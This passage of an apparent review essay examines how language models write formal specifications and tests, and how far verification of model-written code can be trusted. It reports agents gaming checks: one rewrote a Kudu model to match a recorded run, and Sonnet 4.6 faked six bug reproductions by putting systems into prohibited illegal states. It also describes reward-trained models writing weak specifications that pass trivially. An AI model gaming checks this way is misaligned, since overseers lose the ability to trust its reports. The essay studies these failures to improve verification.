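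4. A model works through each function block by block and reports a possible bug if the outcome does not fit the specification.
5. The tool writes a test to trigger the bug and discards the report if ten attempts fail.

For a function $F$ with $n$ callers, the merging step follows the rule

$$P_F = P_1 \vee \dots \vee P_n, \qquad Q_F = Q_1 \wedge \dots \wedge Q_n.$$

The function must handle whatever any caller supplies ($P$) and guarantee what every caller relies on ($Q$). The model applies the rule to English sentences, so it may also have to rephrase them or resolve conflicts.

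Ding and colleagues ran the tool on a 143,000-line C compiler that Anthropic had built with Claude Code. One function in it decides whether a word is a C keyword. To save time, the function first rejects any word that does not begin with one of 16 characters, so it wrongly rejects `nullptr`. A specification that Claude derived from the code alone listed the 16-character rule as a requirement, so the code satisfied that specification. The other specification required the function to recognise the keywords of every C standard from C89 to C23, which exposed the bug. A four-line program that uses `nullptr` confirmed the bug.

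The full tool found 339 bugs in this compiler, while a reduced version that derived specifications from the code alone found 57. This difference does not isolate the effect of deriving specifications from callers, because the reduced version also skipped the block-by-block reasoning and just asked the model whether the code met its specification. It also had no specifications based on background documents such as the C standard, which is a more likely source than any caller for the list of keywords in the `nullptr` example.

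The tool found 522 bugs in four systems written by AI agents, including a database engine and an operating system. The work took about two days and 3.4 billion *tokens*, the units of text that models process. For the compiler, the tool compared results with those of GCC, an established compiler. Where no such reference program exists, the tool compares results with its own specification, so a wrong specification could produce a false bug report. Ding and colleagues give no count of bugs that the developers confirmed.

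### Specula and the errors it had to correct

In *Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026), agents, mostly running on Claude Opus 4.8, write formal specifications in TLA+ that include a model of the existing code and the invariants that it should satisfy. Like Microsoft's CCF team, which also used TLA+, they use trace validation to compare the model with the code and a model checker to look for violations. They then try to reproduce each violation in the running program.

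Specula found 249 bugs, 207 of them new, in 48 open-source systems. The team reported 89 to the developers, who have so far confirmed 68 (about three quarters) and fixed 24. The evidence for the remaining bugs is the team's own reproductions. Model checking exposed 200 of the 249, and the agents noticed the other 49 while reading and modelling the code.

One of the confirmed bugs had been in GCC's library for parallel programs for at least five years. A thread could wake up to do work, find no marker for the waiting work, and go back to sleep, leaving the program stuck. Specula also found two new bugs in HashiCorp Raft, and the developers confirmed both. In one failure it exposed there, a leader whose disk has stalled keeps sending heartbeats, so the other servers never replace it.

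The specifications used to find these bugs were wrong at first. The agents had to repair the model for all 48 systems and at least one invariant for 36. Of the mistakes found while matching models to code, 60.5% were in the models, 17.3% in the invariants and the rest in the code that records what the program does. Of the violations that reached the reproduction stage, 47.5% were real bugs. Slightly more, 48.8%, came from wrong specifications, and the agents dismissed these after finding evidence against them.

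Some of the errors came from applying textbook rules too literally. Raft requires a committed entry to be on disk on a majority of servers, but MongoDB can be configured to count an entry as committed once a majority holds it in memory. The textbook invariant would have produced false alarms, and Specula found the weaker rule in the project's revision history. In SONiC, an operating system for network switches, an agent assumed that the two gateways of a link are never both on standby. The agent needed four counterexamples to reach a correct version of this rule.

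Other errors came from agents trying to pass a check. One agent changed a model of the Kudu database's Raft code to match a recorded run, letting a server in the model delete the end of its log whenever new entries arrived. The model then matched the run, but the model checker found that a delayed message could delete committed data. The real code deletes entries only when they conflict with new ones.

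Agents without this cycle of checks did much worse. On five of the systems, Specula found 62 bugs. Claude Code alone found two and reported five false ones. With standard TLA+ tools, it found three and reported two false ones. All seven false reports came from incorrect specifications.

The choice of model mattered almost as much. With the weaker Sonnet 4.6, Specula found only 10 of the 62 bugs, and with Haiku 4.5 it found none. Sonnet also sent 39 false bugs to the reproduction stage. It eventually classified 33 as false. For the other six, it made the reproduction succeed by putting the running system into an illegal state, which its instructions prohibited and which Opus 4.8 never did.

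These corrections mostly deal with invariants that demand too much, because those raise alarms that people investigate, while a missing invariant raises none. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the agents may miss properties that a system should have, but one cannot tell from their figures how often this happens.

### What the projects leave on trust

Some projects that use models state which parts the proofs do not establish. Succinct, the company behind SP1, had Claude write Lean proofs about its cryptographic protocols. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that writing the "trusted base" was harder than writing the proofs. Claude could write proofs with little supervision because Lean rejects incorrect ones. There is no such check for whether a Lean theorem means the same thing as the paper it formalizes, so people reviewed the two side by side.

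The work exposed an error in the paper. One protocol was supposed to be *perfectly* zero-knowledge, meaning that it reveals nothing beyond the truth of the statement being proved. It was only *statistically* zero-knowledge, which allows a negligible leak, and this weaker guarantee holds only if the other party follows the rules. According to Succinct, the difference does not matter in practice.

SWE-Proof also supplies a set of reference specifications for each tool, which language models wrote too. Unlike the model under test, these models could see the human fix and the hidden tests. Each specification had to accept the repaired code and reject the original bug. The researchers also made 25,457 small changes to the correct programs, across these tasks and a second, larger-scale set. The verifiers rejected 25,163 of the altered programs and accepted 211. Some of the 211 reveal a real weakness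 in the specification, while others change something it leaves open on purpose.

Ma and colleagues name two things that their proofs assume without proof. The first is the behavior of functions that the fix calls but does not change. They checked these assumptions against 25.7 million observations of the real functions and found no contradiction in any specification they released. The second is that the verified program behaves like the Python patch that actually runs. The two gave matching results on all 187.9 million inputs tested. For Velvet and Lean, however, the test ran an agent-written Python translation, which the researchers call the weakest link in the guarantee. They add that nothing can formally guarantee that a specification matches the intent behind the bug report.

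The proof checker also has to be trusted. The Lean bug that Trail of Bits demonstrated in September 2026 affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, including 4.24.0, which SWE-Proof used, though nothing suggests that any of SWE-Proof's proofs exploit it. Such bugs matter little when proofs are written honestly, but Sonnet's six faked reproductions make honesty harder to assume when the writer is a model working towards a passing result.

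## How far the human record predicts errors in model-written specifications

Language models have been writing formal specifications in quantity for only a couple of years, so forecasts about their errors lean heavily on the much longer record of specifications that people wrote. The pessimistic forecast is that models will produce large amounts of "verified" software that does not do what its users want. It combines five claims:

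1. The faults that remain in verified systems gather in specifications and interfaces.
2. A verified component fails only if the code and the specification contain matching mistakes.
3. Matching mistakes are likelier when one model writes both.
4. Training or retrying until a proof passes selects for weak specifications.
5. Models write specifications faster than experts can review them.

Human projects provide direct evidence for claims 1 and 2. Claims 3 to 5 are about what changes when models do the work.

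### Where the remaining faults are

All 16 bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found were in specifications, shims or verification tools, which typically had only a few hundred lines of code. The records of CompCert, HACL* and lean-zip look similar. The pattern should hold for models too, because a proof checker rejects an invalid proof whoever wrote it.

Part of the claim is true by definition, though, because a valid proof rules out faults elsewhere as long as its assumptions hold. The split among the remaining faults is more informative. Shim faults caused most of the harm to users, while most specification errors lay dormant. This split partly reflects what people chose to verify with limited effort. Verdi's developers, for example, left their recovery code unverified, and it had three bugs. If models can also verify that kind of code, specification errors will make up a larger share of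 the remaining faults, even if they become no more common.

### How a faulty program passes

Fonseca and colleagues described the need for matching mistakes as a form of redundancy.

How much this helps depends on three probabilities. Let $q$ be the chance that a piece of code is faulty, meaning that it does something its users would reject. Let $m$ be the chance that faulty code passes verification against the specification written for it, and $a$ the chance that correct code passes. The chance that code is faulty even though it passed is then

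$$P(\text{faulty} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{qm}{qm + (1-q)a}.$$

The values in this table are invented.

| Case | $q$ | $m$ | $a$ | Accepted code that is faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specifications catch most faults | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.6% |
| The same, but most proofs of correct code fail | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 2.7% |
| Specifications miss half of the faults | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 5.8% |
| Faulty and correct code pass equally often | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 10% |

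In the last case, 10% of the code was faulty before verification and 10% of the accepted code is faulty afterwards, so the proofs gave no information. The reason is easier to see if the formula is written as odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{faulty} \mid \text{accepted})}{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{accepted})} = \frac{q}{1-q} \times \frac{m}{a}.$$

Verification multiplies the odds of a fault by $m/a$, so a low $m$ is not enough by itself. A tool that accepts very little faulty code may hardly lower those odds if it also accepts very little correct code.

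In Wang and colleagues' experiment with contest programs, the models' specifications accepted 4% to 9% of the faulty programs, but only about 18% of the correct ones. At those rates, if one program in ten were faulty, roughly 2% to 5% of the accepted programs would be faulty. The true figure could be higher, because the researchers could not classify many of the specifications.

The redundancy argument has exceptions even when people write both the code and the specification. In seL4, PageGetAddress had the same mistake in both, and the 2026 cache fault came from a false assumption instead.

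The argument also treats the code as fixed, but developers keep rewriting code, while a gap in the specification stays until somebody notices it. Suppose each rewrite has a 1% chance of introducing a fault that the specification doesn't rule out because of the gap. After 100 rewrites, the chance of at least one such fault is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. This matters more for agents than for people because agents change code so quickly. For example, lean-zip went through about 650 sets of changes in three months.

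### Do separate authors make separate mistakes?

Having a different author write the specification helps only if different authors make different mistakes. Engineers once relied on this assumption in *N-version programming*, where several teams write the same program from one set of requirements and the finished system takes a majority vote of their outputs. The best-known test of the assumption is Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program for a simple anti-missile system. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests and then ran on a million more.

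Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 gave the right answer on more than 99.9% of the tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, and eight failed together on two of these. The blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that there would have been about 127 tests with multiple failures if the programs had failed independently. If shared mistakes also raised $m$ tenfold, from 0.05 to 0.5, the faulty share of accepted code in the table would rise from 0.6% to 5.8%.

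About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs. One of these was in the test for whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can test this by measuring the angle the points form, which is either 0 or 180 degrees when they are in line, but more than one student handled only one of the two cases. Knight and Leveson blamed a poor understanding of geometry rather than the requirements, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug.

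Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to this one application and did not say that N-version programming never works. Some of its supporters criticised the experiment anyway. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused these critics of making inaccurate statements about the work.

When Yang and colleagues tested C compilers with Csmith, no two unrelated compilers ever produced the same wrong output. They noted the contrast with the 1986 experiment and suspected that it arose because most compiler bugs are in code that transforms an internal representation of the program, and these representations vary a lot between compilers. Csmith also avoids programs whose meaning the C standard leaves open, which removes many of the chances for two teams to misread the same unclear passage.

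So using separate authors may matter less than using different approaches to the problem. The students all had to solve the same geometry problems, while the compilers did the same job on very different internal structures. For specifications, it may help to write the second version in another form, such as general properties instead of a step-by-step rule.

### Shared errors between language models

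In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents, using the original requirements, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 programs they asked for, 48 passed the first 200 tests, and 27 of those made no mistakes on the next million. Two or more programs failed together on 429 tests, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Among programs in the same language, there were 17 to 155 times as many shared failures as expected.

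Most of the shared failures came from one misunderstanding. The task required the smallest circle that encloses three points, but many programs computed the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger. Different agents made this mistake in all three languages.

Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, when Ron and colleagues tried every possible group of three programs. They called this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. But the groups that still failed did so on about 416 tests on average, and none failed on more than 419. Almost all of the remaining failures therefore probably came from the same mistake, which voting could not remove because most of the programs in those groups made it.

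*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve models on 224 programming problems. If two programs fail $F_i$ and $F_j$ of $T$ tests independently, they should both fail about $F_iF_j/T$ of them. On average, 66% of pairs failed together significantly more often than this. On edge cases, such as the largest allowed input, the figure was 72%. Voting among five programs gave 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed when the programs came from a mix of models, and 24% when they came from one model. Changing the prompt made almost no difference. Most of the models were small or already old by mid-2026, so the exact percentages may not apply to the strongest current ones.

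Models also share errors outside programming. On questions about Colombian law, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). A vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though for 98.4% of the questions at least one model answered correctly. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. The usual range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3.

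It is unclear whether better models will share fewer mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models have more correlated errors, but Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' failures differ more from those of other models. The disagreement may come from the tasks, since choosing among fixed answers offers fewer ways to be wrong than writing a program.

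### One model in both roles

None of these experiments compares errors in code with errors in a specification. The closest evidence comes from tests, since a test also specifies what a program should do.

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, collected faulty programs written by five models and had the models write tests for them. Tests written from the task description alone detected 25% of the faults, compared with 14% for tests a model wrote after producing the faulty code. Once a model could see the code, also giving it the description improved detection by only about two percentage points. Asking for step-by-step reasoning or self-checking did not close the gap. The researchers deliberately picked faults that are hard to detect, so the difference between the two detection rates is more informative than the rates themselves.

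*TDD-Agent* (2026) describes an agent that develops tests and code together. In most of its failed cases, the program passed the agent's own tests but failed tests the agent had not seen.

Writing tests in a fresh context helps. Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, had Claude Sonnet 5.5 write three small services and tests for them. A second copy of the model, which had not seen the first copy's conversation or tests, then wrote tests, first from the requirements and then with the code in view. The first copy's tests detected 85% of 46 faults planted in versions of the services, and the second copy's tests detected 95%. GPT-5.5's tests, written in the same role as the second copy's, detected 85%, but the study tried only one model from another company, so it can't separate the effect of using a different model from the effect of using a weaker tester.

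All the programs the builder wrote in this study were correct, so there were no shared misreadings to detect. However, the builder's tests did not cover some subtle behaviour that the code handled properly, which is the testing equivalent of a dormant specification bug. For example, the code correctly tied a payment request to the user instead of the login session, but no test would have failed if a later version got this wrong.

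The claim about matching mistakes is therefore well supported when a model can see its own code while writing the specification. The risk is smaller with a fresh context, though the experiments on voting suggest it does not disappear. Nobody seems to have measured how large the risk is for formal specifications.

### Selecting for weak specifications

Weak specifications are easier to prove, so any process that keeps whatever passes will tend to keep them. This can happen during training or while a model retries a single task.

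In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. *Re:Form* (2025) reports that when the reward depended on whether a specification passed the Dafny verifier, the model began to write weak specifications that passed trivially. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) found a related problem, which it calls "specification hacking", in a model that wrote code for existing specifications. When a specification was weak, the model earned the full reward with code that returned a constant or did nothing.

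Retrying has a similar effect without any training. Suppose that a model leaves the code alone and writes up to $k$ independent versions of the specification until one passes. The chance that faulty code eventually passes rises to

$$m_k = 1 - (1-m)^k,$$

and $a$ rises in the same way. Starting from $q = 0.1$, $m = 0.05$ and $a = 0.9$, the faulty share of accepted code is 0.6% after one attempt. It is about 2.5% if the model may try five times and 6.7% if it may try twenty times. With unlimited attempts everything passes, and the share returns to 10%.

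The SWE-Proof results look like this last case. Almost every submission passed verification, but the verified ones failed the hidden tests nearly as often as Claude's unverified fixes did, so passing verification was very little evidence that a fix was correct.

In practice, a failed proof can also lead a model to find and fix a real bug, which lowers $q$. Developers can also change the reward. *Re:Form* tried rewarding specifications that are at least as strong as a reference version. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) gives a program that passes only because the model weakened the specification a lower score than an honest but incomplete proof. Both remedies need a specification that somebody already trusts.

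*SpecRL* (2026) avoids this requirement by testing whether a specification rejects results that the existing program cannot produce. With this test as the reward, models of four sizes wrote more complete specifications, and more of their specifications passed verification. But the method takes the existing program as its standard, so it makes specifications stronger without bringing them closer to what people wanted. A specification that exactly describes a bug in the program would score well.

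### More specifications than experts can read

Sion and April start from the premise that people cannot review code line by line as fast as agents produce it, but they do not measure it. There is also little data on how fast experts review formal specifications. If an expert needed 15 minutes for each of the 12,504 specifications in Bursuc and colleagues' benchmark, reading them all would take about 3,100 hours, or more than a year and a half of full-time work.

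But people may not need to read everything. In a layered proof, a checker can confirm that each internal specification supports the one above it. Fonseca and colleagues pointed out that this still leaves the topmost specification unchecked, but it is usually much shorter than all the others combined. Sion and April similarly propose a list of what the developers must demonstrate before release, which a person approves before any code exists. The list's length depends on the number of requirements and risks, not on the amount of code.

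The errors in Amazon's library and in CLEVER also show that people can easily overrate the review that human specifications received. Unreviewed model-written specifications may still be better than some that people wrote and reviewed.

### The case against pessimism

Human projects left gaps partly because they had few specialists. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, a blog post on software security, lists scarce expertise and the cost of proofs among the main reasons verification is rare. It estimates that the effort grows with the square of the program's size. Extrapolating from seL4, it estimates that verifying the 55,000 lines of zlib would take about 600 person-years, or 60 if AI made the work ten times faster. The post gives a three- to tenfold speed-up as the most plausible range over the next few years.

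By contrast, lean-zip took about three months. The comparison is loose, because lean-zip is a new program designed for proof and is only partly verified. Even so, the effort required for proofs seems to have fallen much faster than the post predicted.

When proofs take little effort, verifying the shim becomes realistic too. The archive reader in lean-zip and the small amount of unverified C in HACL* are obvious candidates. Their developers knew how to verify such code but chose to spend their time on other work.

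Testing specifications has also become cheaper. Fonseca and colleagues' toolkit had to try changes at random, whereas a model can suggest plausible faults directly. In Sion and April's study, checking each program with a fresh copy of the model took about 67,000 to 126,000 tokens, which cost very little compared with a specialist's time.

Models can also write a second specification to compare with the first. In 1986, Knight and Leveson described a project that used this approach, in which engineers prepared two independent formal specifications and used mathematical methods to look for contradictions before anyone wrote the program. They contrasted it with an experiment in which one person had written all the specifications, in three different languages, so their independence was "syntactic only". The same warning applies to one model writing three specifications in one conversation.

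The optimistic case is weakest where a requirement is missing. In the post on software security, AI is expected to help people formalise their wishes, but "we need to know what we want". Models can help by asking questions. In Sion and April's study, the checking model raised at least one question about the requirements in 91% of runs, such as whether an empty payment key is valid. But it never asked whether an administrator may read everyone's documents, the researchers' own example of an open question.

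Opinions differ most on how far to trust models that check each other. Sion and April would never accept the builder's own tests as sufficient evidence, and they leave the decision to release software to a person. Ron and colleagues see practical value in combining several agents even though their failures overlap. Nogueira and colleagues are more cautious, because voting gave less than half the benefit it would have given if failures were independent. These positions are compatible, since a second model's check can be useful but much less useful than it appears. The optimists have the better argument about shims and the effort proof takes, while the pessimists have the better argument about specifications that a model writes for its own code and then revises until they pass.

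### Predictions that data could refute

Researchers could measure $m$ and $a$ directly. They would take programs known to be right or wrong, have models write specifications under different working arrangements, and count how many of each kind pass. If the analysis above is correct, such experiments and later audits should give these results:

| Prediction | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| In model-built software whose proofs an outsider has rerun, fewer than one in ten confirmed faults violate a proved specification. | A higher share in an audit that finds at least 50 faults |
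| A model's specifications accept its own faulty code more often when it has the code in view than when it works from the requirements in a fresh context. | No measurable difference across several hundred faulty programs |
| A second specification exposes more errors if it comes from a different company's model of equal ability than if it comes from the same model. | No advantage for the different model |
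| If the reward in training depends only on passing the verifier, specifications accept a growing share of deliberately broken programs as training continues. | A share that stays level or falls |
| In systems where models have also verified the shim, missing requirements cause more failures for users than shim faults do. | Shim faults still cause more |
| Gaps in specifications cause more failures in programs that agents rewrite often than in similar programs that seldom change. | A failure rate that does not rise with the number of rewrites |
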